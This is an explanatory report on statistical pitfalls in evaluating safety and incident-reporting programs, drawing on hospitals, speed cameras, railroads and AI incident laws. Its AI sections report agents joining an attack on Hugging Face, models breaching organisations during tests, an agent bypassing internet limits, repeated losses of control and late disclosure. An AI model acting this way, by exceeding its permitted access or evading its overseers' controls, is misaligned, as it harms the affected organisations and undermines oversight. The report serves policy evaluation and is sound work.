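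One comparison did favour the initiative. Among the medical patients whose notes the researchers reviewed, mortality fell from 10.3% to 6.1% in participating hospitals and rose from 17.3% to 21.4% in the others. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. Benning and colleagues did not attribute the difference to the initiative, because reviewers had classed fewer than 8% of the deaths as avoidable, and changes in that share were too small to explain it. The two groups' mortality rates were also far apart at the start, which suggests that their patients differed in ways the matching had missed.

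The initiative's first phase had a similar outcome. Evaluators compared four participating hospitals with 18 others, and only one of 11 changes in staff survey measures favoured the participants, according to the review *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care*. Outside medicine, a comparison area at one C3RS pilot site improved as much as the area that had the program.

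### Why comparison groups improve too

Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call this pattern a "rising tide". They explain that the concern that prompts a safety program is usually widespread. If newspapers are full of stories about hospital infections, a charity may fund an infection program in nine hospitals, but managers at the other hospitals read the same stories and start their own improvements. The difference between the two groups then shrinks.

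Background trends affect randomised trials too. In the randomised MERIT trial, some hospitals set up emergency teams for patients whose condition was getting worse. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care fell by 0.39 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the teams and by 1.41 in hospitals without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random assignment made the groups comparable, but hospitals everywhere were getting better at looking after such patients.

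A comparison group can also improve because it copies the program, which epidemiologists call *contamination*. In that case the program has helped both groups, and comparing them understates its benefit. If the other hospitals improved for reasons of their own, the comparison correctly shows how little the program added.

Chen and colleagues suggest four kinds of evidence for a rising tide. The strongest is data showing that organisations outside the study improved at a similar pace. The second is evidence that both groups were already improving before the program started. The third is interviews in which staff explain why they changed their practice, and the fourth is press coverage or government reports that show general concern about the problem.

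A program to shorten surgical patients' stays, which began at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 1993, meets several of these tests. Stays fell there and at neighbouring hospitals without the program, and both declines had begun before the program started. The average US hospital stay also fell, from 9.1 days in 1990 to 7.8 in 1995. Staff at the neighbouring hospitals told interviewers that competition had pushed them to become more efficient.

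For the Safer Patients Initiative, the researchers chose the comparison hospitals and gathered their data only afterwards, so knowing they were in a study could not have changed how those hospitals behaved. This makes it less likely that they copied the initiative's methods, though staff could still have heard about them from colleagues.

Matching Michigan, another English program, shows how a background trend can become visible even when almost everyone takes part. Between 2009 and 2011, nearly every intensive care unit in England joined this attempt to repeat an American success in preventing bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, which are tubes that doctors place in large veins. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that the infection rate in adult units fell by 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 days of catheter use.

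The details made it hard to attribute the decline to the training. Units joined in groups, and each new group's infection rate was already close to the rate the previous group had reached after training. Infections that patients caught before reaching intensive care fell in parallel, although the program did nothing about them. England's hospitals were by then several years into a national effort against infections, and the training did not noticeably speed up the decline.

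Chen and colleagues argue that if a program adds nothing measurable while outcomes are already improving, a health minister has good reason not to pay for more of it there and then. But the same program might still help in a country where nobody else is working on the problem. A program can also produce a measurable benefit on top of a general improvement. One evaluation of training for surgical teams found a significant reduction in deaths even though mortality in the comparison group was falling by 7% a year.

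Evaluators of reporting programs should expect strong tides, because an industry that agrees to report its errors has usually become worried about them already.

### The year after a disaster

Governments often launch reporting programs after a disaster or a run of accidents. An unusually bad year is partly bad luck, so a more ordinary year tends to follow, even when there is no underlying trend. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and it makes a program seem to reduce accidents even if it had no effect.

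Suppose an industry has an average of four serious accidents a year and that its safety never changes. The accidents happen independently, so the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events occur at random at a constant average rate. A count of eight or more has a probability of 5.1%, so it happens about once in 20 years. Suppose also that the government launches a reporting program only after such a year. The average count in the years that trigger a launch is

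4 × P(7 or more) ÷ P(8 or more) = 4 × 0.111 ÷ 0.051 ≈ 8.7

The average for the following year is four, as always. On average, then, accidents fall by 54% after a program that does nothing.

If 100 railroads all have the same true average of four accidents a year, about five of them will have eight or more in any given year through bad luck alone. If a regulator gives a reporting program to those five, their combined total will fall from about 43 to about 20 the next year. The other 95 will have slightly more accidents than the year before, because that group excludes the unluckiest railroads but still includes the lucky ones.

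The size of the false effect depends on which years the evaluator uses as the baseline:

| Baseline | Average before | Average after | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bad year alone | 8.7 | 4 | 54% |
| Three years, ending with the bad year | 5.6 | 4 | 28% |
| Three years, ending just before the bad year | 4 | 4 | 0% |

A longer baseline reduces the problem, and leaving out the year that prompted the program removes it, but only if the true accident rate stayed the same throughout.

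### How road engineers correct for bad luck

Road safety researchers have studied regression to the mean closely, because authorities usually treat the stretches of road that have recently had the most crashes. In *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method*, Hauer, Harwood and colleagues explain that correcting for regression to the mean matters whenever a site's accident history is connected with the reason for studying the site. Texas A&M University's *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021) traces the empirical Bayes method to a 1981 paper by English researchers and says Ezra Hauer later refined it.

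The *empirical Bayes* method combines a site's own record with the record of similar sites:

M = αμ + (1 − α)X, where α = K ÷ (K + μ)

- **X** is the number of accidents recorded at the site before treatment.
- **μ** (mu) is the number expected over the same period at a typical site with the same kind of road and the same traffic.
- **K** describes how alike those similar sites are. When K is large, their true accident rates hardly differ.
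- **α** (alpha) is the weight on the typical site. It lies between 0 and 1.
- **M** is the estimate of how many accidents the site would have had over that period with average luck.

Suppose a stretch of road had eight accidents in three years, while similar stretches averaged four. With K = 1.9, a value researchers have used for one class of British road, α is 1.9 ÷ 5.9 ≈ 0.32, and M is 0.32 × 4 + 0.68 × 8 ≈ 6.7. This value of M implies that the road is more dangerous than average, but less dangerous than its record suggests. If the road has six accidents in the three years after treatment, the raw reduction is 25% and the corrected reduction is 11%.

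The imaginary railroads are an extreme case because their true rates are identical, which makes K infinite and α equal to 1. The correction therefore gives no weight to a railroad's own bad year, and the resulting estimate is four accidents, which is correct.

In June 2004 the British government announced a 40% fall in deaths and serious injuries at speed camera sites, according to Hansard (2004), the record of the UK Parliament. The evaluation behind that figure had allowed for the national trend but not for regression to the mean. Under the guidelines, new cameras were meant for sites with at least eight injury accidents per kilometre in the previous three years, four of them fatal or serious, so authorities were choosing sites partly because chance had raised their accident counts.

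Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, applied the correction to 62 fixed cameras on roads with a 30 mph limit. They had three years of accident records before each camera and an average of 2.3 years after it. They split the change in accidents within 500 metres of the cameras into its likely causes:

| | Fatal and serious accidents | All injury accidents |
|---|---|---|
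| **Observed change** | −34% | −26% |
| Regression to the mean | −18 | −5 |
| National trend | −5 | +4 |
| Traffic that moved to other roads | −5 | −5 |
| Slower driving and other changes in behaviour | −6 | −19 |

(The right-hand column does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

More than half the fall in fatal and serious accidents was due to regression to the mean. After accounting for that, the estimated effect of the cameras was an 11% reduction, with an uncertainty range from a 26% reduction to a 9% increase. Part of that 11% might not have reduced accidents nationally, because some drivers had switched to other roads and may have crashed there instead.

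For injury accidents of all kinds, most of the reduction remained. The cameras accounted for a statistically significant 25% reduction, plausibly because average speeds had fallen by 4.4 mph. The two columns differ largely because serious accidents are rarer. These sites had about 0.9 serious accidents per kilometre a year, compared with 5.3 injury accidents in total, so chance had a proportionally larger effect on the serious accident counts. Reporting programs for aviation or AI aim to prevent events much rarer than either, so their evaluators should worry even more about regression to the mean.

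The same problem can make a good measure look harmful. Newspapers listed the "worst" cameras, where serious accidents rose after installation. Mountain and colleagues point out that some of these sites may, by chance, have had unusually few serious accidents in the years before.

The national evaluation later tried to correct its figures for regression to the mean, and *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop 2010) reports the results. At urban mobile cameras, which police set up from time to time, fatal and serious collisions fell by 51.6% after allowing for trend alone, but by 17.6% after also allowing for regression to the mean. At urban fixed cameras, the same correction reduced the estimated fall from 38.9% to 23.5%.

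These corrected figures cover only 216 of more than 4,000 sites, because few local partnerships could supply the extra data. Two-thirds of the fixed cameras at these sites were in Staffordshire, where cameras had performed unusually badly. After allowing for trend and luck as well as he could, Allsop still estimated that cameras across Britain had prevented around 1,000 deaths and serious injuries in the year to March 2004. His estimate was partly a matter of judgement, but it seems more likely than no effect, since drivers did slow down.

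Another approach is to leave the unlucky period out of the baseline. Years can pass between the accidents that lead an authority to choose a site and the camera's first day of operation. Finney, whose work appears in TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts*, built his baseline from the period before site selection and the gap between selection and installation. He concluded that the entire fall in deaths and serious injuries at the mobile cameras he studied was regression to the mean. Allsop used a similar method on fixed cameras and found that they did reduce injury collisions. Both could be right, since they studied different types of camera.

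An evaluator of a reporting program could use the same approach, because a government usually takes months or years after a disaster to pass a law and open an office. But companies often tighten their own procedures right after the disaster, so accidents may fall during that time because of those changes and not just luck.

### When the correction fails

The empirical Bayes method needs a group of similar sites, which is hard to find even for roads. Allsop quotes an analyst as saying, "Give me an appropriate mean, and I will gladly allow for regression to it!" Britain has thousands of comparable stretches of road, but the United States has a single air traffic control system. An evaluator with only one national series cannot calculate μ or K.

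The evaluator could use the system's own earlier years as a substitute, but only if the underlying risk was stable. Mountain and colleagues had to adjust for changing risk even with a good set of comparison roads. Their model was based on accidents between 1980 and 1991, and roads had been getting about 2% safer each year, so for a camera installed in 2001 they multiplied the model's prediction by 0.76. Otherwise they would have expected too many accidents and overestimated the cameras' benefit. AI systems change far faster than roads, so a reference rate for them might be out of date within months.

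A disaster may also reveal a real rise in risk. Suppose new equipment has doubled a railroad's true rate from four accidents a year to eight. A reporting program helps engineers find the fault, and the rate returns to four. An evaluator who corrects for luck by treating the rate at other railroads, which don't use the equipment, as normal will wrongly attribute much of the drop to luck.

The accident count can be the same whether the risk rose or the railroad had bad luck, but accident investigators can sometimes tell which happened. If they trace most of the eight accidents to a part that the railroad installed in January, the risk has probably changed. Bad luck is more likely if they find eight unrelated causes that have all existed for years. An evaluator should write down this judgement before seeing the results, because people who want the program to look good will be tempted to call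 every disaster a real rise in risk.

### Reforms that start together

Even an evaluator who handles trends and luck perfectly must separate the effect of the reporting program from the effects of the other changes that usually follow a disaster. Regulators write new rules, companies replace managers and buy equipment, and frightened staff take more care. The program may be one of a dozen changes in the same few months.

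Suppose a reporting duty and a new inspection regime begin on the same day at every company, and the accident rate then falls by 20%. The rate ratio of 0.8 is the product of the two effects. The reporting duty may have multiplied the rate by 0.8 and the inspections by 1, or the other way round, or each may have multiplied it by about 0.89. Every split fits the data equally well, because no company had one reform without the other in any month. More years of data will make the estimate of the combined effect more precise, but won't show how much each reform contributed. Statistical software may still print a separate number for each reform if the evaluator adds further assumptions, but the split will then depend on those assumptions.

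AI companies went through a similar burst of reform in 2026. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July, during a test of their hacking abilities. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

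Several changes followed within about ten weeks:

- **Training pauses.** OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
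- **Embedded evaluators.** In September Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it, according to ANI (September 2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*.
- **A second pause at OpenAI.** The company stopped training its most capable models later that month, after another agent got around limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.
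- **The White House accord.** On September 29, six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

An evaluator of New York's reporting duty, which starts in January 2027, might compare break-ins by AI agents in the second half of 2026 with those in the first half of 2027 and find that they had halved. But July may have been, by chance, an unusually bad month. The companies may have fixed the faults that the attacks exposed, the outside evaluators may have caught others, and the new law may have made developers more careful. The evaluator would have no sound way to estimate how much of the drop was due to the law.

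The pauses also reduced exposure, which an evaluator can correct for by dividing incidents by hours of agent work. But the companies paused their most capable models and riskiest training, so the remaining hours were probably safer than average. The incident rate could therefore fall during a pause and rise when training resumed, without any change in how well anyone managed the risk. An evaluator would need separate rates for each kind of model and task.

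### What can separate them

Different start dates help separate a program's effect from other changes if they are far enough apart. England's Cleanyourhands campaign promoted hand hygiene in every hospital while the government was also running other measures against infection. Stone, Fuller and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of the national Cleanyourhands campaign to reduce Staphylococcus aureus bacteraemia*, followed hospitals for four years. Use of soap and hand rub nearly tripled, from 21.8 to 59.8 millilitres per patient per day, and MRSA bloodstream infections fell from 1.88 to 0.91 per 10,000 bed days. It is hard to establish how much of that fall the campaign caused, because it reached the whole country.

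Government improvement teams, however, visited different hospitals at different times, so Stone and colleagues could compare infection rates after a visit with rates at other times, while allowing for the other national measures. MRSA infections were 9% lower and *C. difficile* infections 20% lower for at least six months after each visit. This is better evidence that the visits worked than the national decline is that the campaign worked, but regression to the mean could still explain part of the difference if the teams went to hospitals where infections had just surged.

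The AI measures of 2026 probably start too close together for their effects to be separated. A few weeks separate the first pause from the promise of embedded evaluators, and serious incidents are too rare to measure a change over so short a time. New York's law starts about three months after the accord, but companies will need time after signing the accord to carry out everything in it. The effects of a voluntary reporting program that opened in 2028 would be easier to distinguish from those of the 2026 reforms, unless another disaster had set off a new round of reforms.

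Evaluators can also separate the effects of reforms that have **different targets**. Matching Michigan was meant to prevent infections in intensive care, so when infections from elsewhere in the hospital fell just as fast, something broader was probably responsible. An evaluator of an AI incident reporting program could make a similar comparison. A pause in training might prevent agents from escaping during training, but it should have little direct effect on the medical advice that a released chatbot gives. If a reporting program focused on medical advice, and errors in that advice fell while other kinds of error did not, the program would be a more likely cause than the general increase in caution.

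This comparison only works if the program doesn't affect the other events. A nurse who learns to wash her hands properly in intensive care will also do so on other wards. An AI company that fixes a fault after a report about medical advice may improve its legal advice at the same time. The comparison would then show no benefit even though the program worked.

**Comparing different places** is the most familiar solution, because a reform that reaches everyone also affects the comparison group. This is hard to do for AI because the same few developers signed the accord, accepted outside evaluators and will fall under New York's law. Many more companies, such as banks and hospitals, use AI agents, and a program that enrolled only some of them would leave others for comparison.

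Organisers can also avoid making other reforms in the places they want to study. Britain allowed a new speed camera only where there was no other obvious way to make the road safer. Allsop notes that this made the cameras easier to evaluate, because nobody was rebuilding a junction at the same site. Asking AI companies to hold back urgent security fixes after a disaster for a cleaner study would be irresponsible. But a program that starts in a quieter period could ask companies to record the dates of their other safety changes, which would take little effort.

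Evaluators don't always need to separate the effects of the reforms. A government deciding whether to keep the whole package only needs to know the combined effect. Some of the other reforms may also be part of how the program works. If reports reveal that AI agents keep escaping through the same software fault, and a regulator then orders companies to fix it, the order is one of the ways reporting prevented harm. An evaluator who adjusted for the order as a rival explanation would underestimate the program's effect.

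## Rare outcomes and how long an effect takes to show

Even with a complete count of accidents and a good answer to every rival explanation, an evaluator may have too few accidents to tell whether a program worked. This problem is worst for the outcomes people most want to prevent, such as plane crashes and catastrophic AI failures, because they are so rare.

### How much a small count varies by chance

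The formula for the Poisson distribution, with an average of μ accidents a year, is

P(k accidents) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

The standard deviation of a Poisson count, its typical distance from the average, is the square root of that average. A count that averages 200 typically varies by about 14, or 7%, while one that averages 2 varies by about 1.4, or 71%.

To compare two equal periods, evaluators usually take the natural logarithm of the rate ratio. Its approximate *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

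SE = √(1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the numbers of events before and after the change. Multiplying and dividing the rate ratio by e^(1.96 × SE) gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. In each row below, accidents fell by half.

| Accidents before | Accidents after | SE | 95% interval for the rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.05 to 5.5 |
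| 20 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.23 to 1.07 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.39 to 0.64 |

A fall from two accidents to one is compatible with a program that prevents 95% of accidents and with a program that makes them five times as common. Even a fall from 20 to 10 could be chance, because the confidence interval for the ratio of accidents after the program to accidents before it includes 1, which would mean no change.

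### Working out the wait

Before starting a study, an evaluator can calculate how long it will take to collect enough events. The usual standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. Such a test has a 5% chance of finding a benefit or a harm when the program does nothing, and an 80% chance of detecting the effect the evaluator is looking for if the program has it.

To pass the 5% test, the estimated log rate ratio must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to pass 80% of the time, the true value must lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in total. If the true rate ratio is r and exposure stays the same, the evaluator can expect r × a events after the change. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to the size of ln r gives the number of events needed before it:

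a = (2.8 ÷ ln r)² × (1 + 1/r)

For a halving, this is (2.8 ÷ 0.693)² × 3 ≈ 49 events. For a 20% fall, it is (2.8 ÷ 0.223)² × 2.25 ≈ 354 events. Dividing by the yearly number of events gives the length of each period:

| Events per year before the program | Years on each side to detect a halving | Years on each side to detect a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 177 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 18 |
| 200 | 0.25 (3 months) | 1.8 |

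A longer record from before the program shortens the wait, but only up to a point. If there were two events a year before the program, an evaluator who knew that rate exactly would still have to wait about 16 years after the launch to detect that it had halved.

The approximation is inaccurate when one of the counts is close to zero, but an exact calculation is easy. If the program has no effect and the periods are equal, each accident is as likely to fall after the launch as before it. Six accidents before and none after would be significant at the 5% level (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 3%), while five and none would not (6%). To have an 80% chance of at least six accidents in the first period, the expected number has to be about eight. So at two accidents a year, detecting the effect of even a program that prevented every accident would take about four years of data before the launch and four years after.

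All these figures hold only if nothing else changes, which is less likely the longer the study runs. Over 25 years, an industry will replace most of its equipment and many of its rules.

### "No effect found" and "no effect"

Suppose accidents fall from 20 to 18 and the evaluator reports that the change was not significant. The study was too small to show whether the program works. The 95% interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.70, so the program may have cut accidents by about half or increased them by as much as 70%.

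If events instead fell from 2,000 to 1,980, the change would also be insignificant, but the interval would run from 0.93 to 1.05, ruling out a reduction of more than about 7%. The evaluator could then fairly say that the program made little difference. An evaluator claiming that a program has no useful effect should say in advance how large a useful effect would be, then check whether the interval excludes it.

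Small studies also tend to overstate any improvement they find. If there were 20 accidents before the program, the count has to fall to 9 or fewer, a reduction of at least 55%, for the formula above to give a significant result. If the program's true effect is a 20% reduction, any study of this size that finds a significant improvement will therefore greatly overestimate it. Program managers are more likely to publicise such a study than the many that found no significant effect.

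### A year without accidents

With an average of μ accidents a year, the probability of a year with none is e^(−μ), which drops to 5% when μ is about 3. This is the basis of the *rule of three*, which puts the upper 95% bound on the true rate after zero events at about 3 divided by the exposure. A company whose AI agents work for 10 million hours without a serious incident can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3 per million hours. After one year without accidents, an industry can say only that its average is probably below three a year.

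If that industry had previously averaged two accidents a year, about one year in seven would pass without an accident even with no program. A program that halved the rate would raise that probability to 37%, so one accident-free year is only weak evidence that the program worked. It would take 30 accident-free years in a row to show that the average is below one accident per decade.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed an accident. If people record only half of all accidents, the bound doubles to 6 divided by the exposure. Accidents can also come to light late, so a quarter with none on record at an AI company may turn out a year later to have had some. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that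 it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them.

### One failure, many copies

The Poisson calculations assume that events are independent, but a single fault in an AI model used by thousands of customers can cause the same failure in many places at once. An evaluator who has seen the first failure learns little from the repeats. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a record-keeper could count it as one incident or 700.

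Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure, or harm spread across many deployments, should count as one incident or many. The answer could decide whether a catastrophe has legally occurred. The California Legislature set a threshold of more than $1 billion in damage from "a single incident" but did not define "incident". If copies of one model carried out 60 unsupervised cyberattacks that each did $20 million of damage, the $1.2 billion total would meet the threshold if a regulator counted the attacks as one incident, but not if it counted each attack separately.

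Clustering also lengthens the wait. If every fault causes exactly ten failures, 200 failures a year carry as much information as 20 independent events, so detecting a halving takes 2.5 years instead of three months. More generally, clustering multiplies the wait by

(average of m²) ÷ (average of m)

where m is the number of failures that each fault causes. Uneven clusters are much worse than even ones. Suppose nine faults in ten cause one failure each and the tenth causes 91. The average is still ten, but the multiplier is 829 ÷ 10 ≈ 83, so the same 200 failures are worth only 2.4 independent events. Detecting a halving would take about 20 years.

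An evaluator could count distinct faults instead, which are closer to independent, but that may hide the program's main benefit. A reporting program often can't prevent a fault's first failure, but it can warn other users before the fault causes more. If it cut the average number of failures per fault from ten to two, the number of distinct faults would stay the same. The evaluator should therefore record both failures and faults, and calculate the uncertainty from the number of faults.

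### When one catastrophe outweighs everything else

In many fields the severity of accidents is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few very large events account for much of the total harm. Suppose an industry has 100 small incidents a year, costing $100,000 each, and one catastrophe every 50 years on average, costing $10 billion. The small incidents cost $10 million a year. The catastrophes cost an average of $200 million a year, or 95% of the expected harm, yet there is an 82% chance that none will happen during a ten-year study.

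A program that halved the number of small incidents could show a statistically significant result in about six months, but it would reduce expected harm by only 2%. Halving the risk of catastrophe would reduce expected harm by almost half, but nobody could detect the effect in the data.

Measuring total cost instead of the number of events does not solve this. If the one catastrophe happens in the decade before the program, total cost will fall from $10.1 billion to $100 million, a 99% reduction, even if the program had no effect. If it happens in the decade after, the program will seem to have greatly increased costs. Evaluators sometimes leave out the extreme event, as the C3RS evaluators did with a derailment that cost over $2 million. This makes the comparison steadier, but it removes the kind of event that does most of the damage.

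### How many AI incidents there would be to count

California has not yet published a count of critical safety incidents. Its first annual report is due in 2027, and Cal OES gives no totals on its reporting page.

The counts that do exist use looser definitions. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of such behaviour by its models. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that no court has tested the allegations and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. The AI Incident Database had numbered its entries up to at least 1,697 by September 2026, but its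 definition is broad enough that entry 1,697 is about a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing.

None of these figures estimates how often incidents meet California's definition, which excludes most incidents that injure nobody. The clause on deceptive models does cover incidents without injuries, but companies have to judge whether the deception shows a "materially" higher catastrophic risk, and the statute's definitions give no numerical threshold. The whole industry might plausibly have anywhere from one qualifying incident every five years to 20 a year. Detecting a halving would take about 245 years on each side at the lowest rate and 2.5 years at the highest. The lowest rate seems more realistic for the clauses that require death or injury. If no catastrophe occurs in the law's first three years, an average of one a year will still be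 possible under the rule of three.

The 80 losses of control would be more useful. If they happened in one year and were independent, an evaluator could detect a halving in about seven months. But if they came from ten faults that each caused eight incidents, detecting it would take almost five years. The complaint's opening pages do not give the period the incidents cover, and according to them, OpenAI refused to provide details of the incidents.

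A count of reports may also include events that don't meet the legal definition. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI filed in Europe and that the EU's AI Act may not have required. Precautionary reports like this are useful to regulators, but a few of them could double a small annual count.

Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, expect serious AI incidents to become more frequent as capabilities improve. Evaluators would then wait less time for enough incidents to detect an effect, but only because more serious harm had occurred. The incident rate from before the program would also be a poor guide to what would have happened without it.

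### Ways to learn more from few events

The simplest remedy is to **lower the severity threshold**. Mountain and colleagues could show that speed cameras reduced injury accidents overall, but could not show a reduction in the much rarer serious ones. If an AI program counted losses of control that injured nobody, it would have far more events to analyze.

Lowering the severity threshold for counting an event reduces the error due to chance, but it increases the error due to changes in reporting, because minor events are easier to miss or hide. A company can hardly conceal a death for long, but whether anyone records a harmless escape depends on its monitoring and its managers. More data will not fix this reporting error. A lower threshold also helps only if fewer minor events mean fewer severe ones. The evaluator should choose the threshold before seeing any results, because someone who tries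 five thresholds has up to a 23% chance of finding a statistically significant effect when the program has none.

Another remedy is to **pool events across companies or countries**. Ten companies with two incidents a year each have 20 in total, which cuts the time needed to detect a halving of the rate from 25 years to 2.5. But there are few frontier developers, and including more jurisdictions adds few new ones. The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover much the same companies, so a company could report one incident in all three states. An evaluator who added up the states' totals without removing duplicates would count it three times.

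Definitions also differ, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an imperfect consensus in which US state bills share core priorities with international approaches. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU's definition of a serious incident includes infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory hiring system could meet that definition but not California's. If OpenAI's spokesperson is right that every major laboratory has the same problem, incidents at different companies may share causes, so pooling them would add less information than pooling the same number of independent incidents.

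**Bayesian estimation** lets an evaluator combine the data with a *prior*, a statement of which effects were plausible before the data came in. Suppose a sceptic's best guess is that a program does nothing, and she is 95% sure that its true effect lies somewhere between halving the accident rate and doubling it. On the logarithmic scale, this is a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.354. Her new estimate is the observed log rate ratio multiplied by

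w = 0.354² ÷ (0.354² + SE²)

When events are few, the standard error is large and w is close to zero, so she hardly changes her mind:

| Accidents before and after | Observed rate ratio | Sceptic's estimate | Sceptic's probability that the program reduced accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 56% |
| 20 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 89% |
| 200 and 100 | 0.50 | 0.54 | Over 99% |

This is more useful to a government than "not significant", because a government has to decide anyway, and an 89% chance of a benefit may be enough to justify a cheap program. The weakness is that the prior largely determines the result when data are scarcest. An enthusiast whose best guess is that the program halves accidents, with the same degree of uncertainty, would give a 98% probability that it helped after seeing accidents fall from two to one, which is about the probability he would have given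 before seeing any data.

Evaluators should publish their prior before they see the results, and show how the conclusion changes under a more sceptical or more hopeful one. In road safety, the empirical Bayes method avoids much of the dispute over which prior to use by taking it from similar sites, but AI has no equivalent group of sites. Reviewers found no improvement in clinical outcomes from hospital reporting systems, which gives little support for a hopeful prior.

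For the worst outcomes, we may have to accept that nobody can test the effect. In the invented industry above, catastrophes cost an average of $200 million a year, so a reporting program that costs $5 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by 2.5%. At one catastrophe every 50 years, detecting a reduction that small would take more than a million years of data on each side of the comparison. No study could supply statistical proof that the program prevents catastrophes, so it is unreasonable for critics to demand it or for supporters to claim they have it.

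The decision then has to rest on other evidence, such as whether companies fixed the reported faults and whether testers can still reproduce the same failures. A government should say so before the program starts, because otherwise people will judge the program by whether a disaster happens. Even if the program halved the risk of catastrophe in that industry, there would still be about a 10% chance of one in the program's first ten years.

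## Interrupted time series

An *interrupted time series* projects the trend from before the program and compares later observations with that projection. When harm is common enough to count every month, this is better than comparing averages from before and after the program. The design needs no comparison group, so an evaluator can use it even when a program covers a whole industry.

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, demonstrate the design on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on January 10, 2005. They used 59 monthly counts of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks. The analysis has four steps:

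1. Choose an outcome and a time unit. The outcome should respond quickly or after a known delay. Coronary admissions qualify because the acute risk from smoke fades soon after people stop breathing it. Lung cancer would not, because it takes years to develop.
2. Fit a trend to the months before the ban.
3. Project that trend into the months after it.
4. Measure the gap between the projection and what happened.

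Heart attack admissions were 11% lower than projected. Interrupted time series usually use monthly counts. Weekly counts would give more data points but the same number of heart attacks, so they add less information than they seem to.

### The regression and a worked example

For counts of events, evaluators often fit a *segmented Poisson regression*, which allows the trend to change when the program starts:

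ln(expected events in month t) = ln(exposure in month t) + β₀ + β₁t + β₂X + β₃X(t − t₀)

Here t is the number of months since the start of the data, and t₀ is the month in which the program begins. X is 0 before the program and 1 from t₀ onwards. The exposure term turns the count into a rate. Raising e to the power of each coefficient turns it into something easier to read:

- **e^β₀** is the starting level, the event rate in month 0.
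- **e^β₁** is the prior trend, the factor by which the rate changed each month before the program.
- **e^β₂** is the step change, the factor by which the rate jumped or dropped when the program began.
- **e^β₃** is the change of slope, an extra factor that applies each month after that.

Suppose a group of railroads has 20 yard accidents per million cars moved in month 0, and the rate is falling by 1% a month. A reporting program starts in month 24. The rate immediately drops by 10% and then falls by an extra 0.5% a month. The four values are 20 per million for the starting rate, 0.99 for the original monthly trend, 0.90 for the immediate drop and 0.995 for the change in trend.

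| Month | Cars moved | Accidents projected without the program | Accidents with the program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.4 million | 85 | 76 | 0.90 |
| 36 | 5.8 million | 81 | 68 | 0.85 |
| 47 | 6.0 million | 75 | 60 | 0.80 |

The average accident rate is 33% lower in the two years after the launch than in the two years before. It is only 15% lower than the projection, so nearly two-thirds of the apparent improvement would have happened anyway.

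The step coefficient is easy to misread. *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to write the last term. Some researchers multiply X by the time since the program began, as above, while others, including Lopez Bernal and colleagues, multiply it by the time since the data began. Both versions produce the same fitted lines, but in the second, β₂ measures the gap between the two lines at month 0, before the program existed. For the railroads, the second version would give a ratio of 1.015, which looks like a 1.5% increase in accidents.

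Wang and colleagues fitted the Italian data both ways and found that the immediate drop in coronary admissions was significant (p = 0.002), while the coefficient that people mistake for it was not (p = 0.18).

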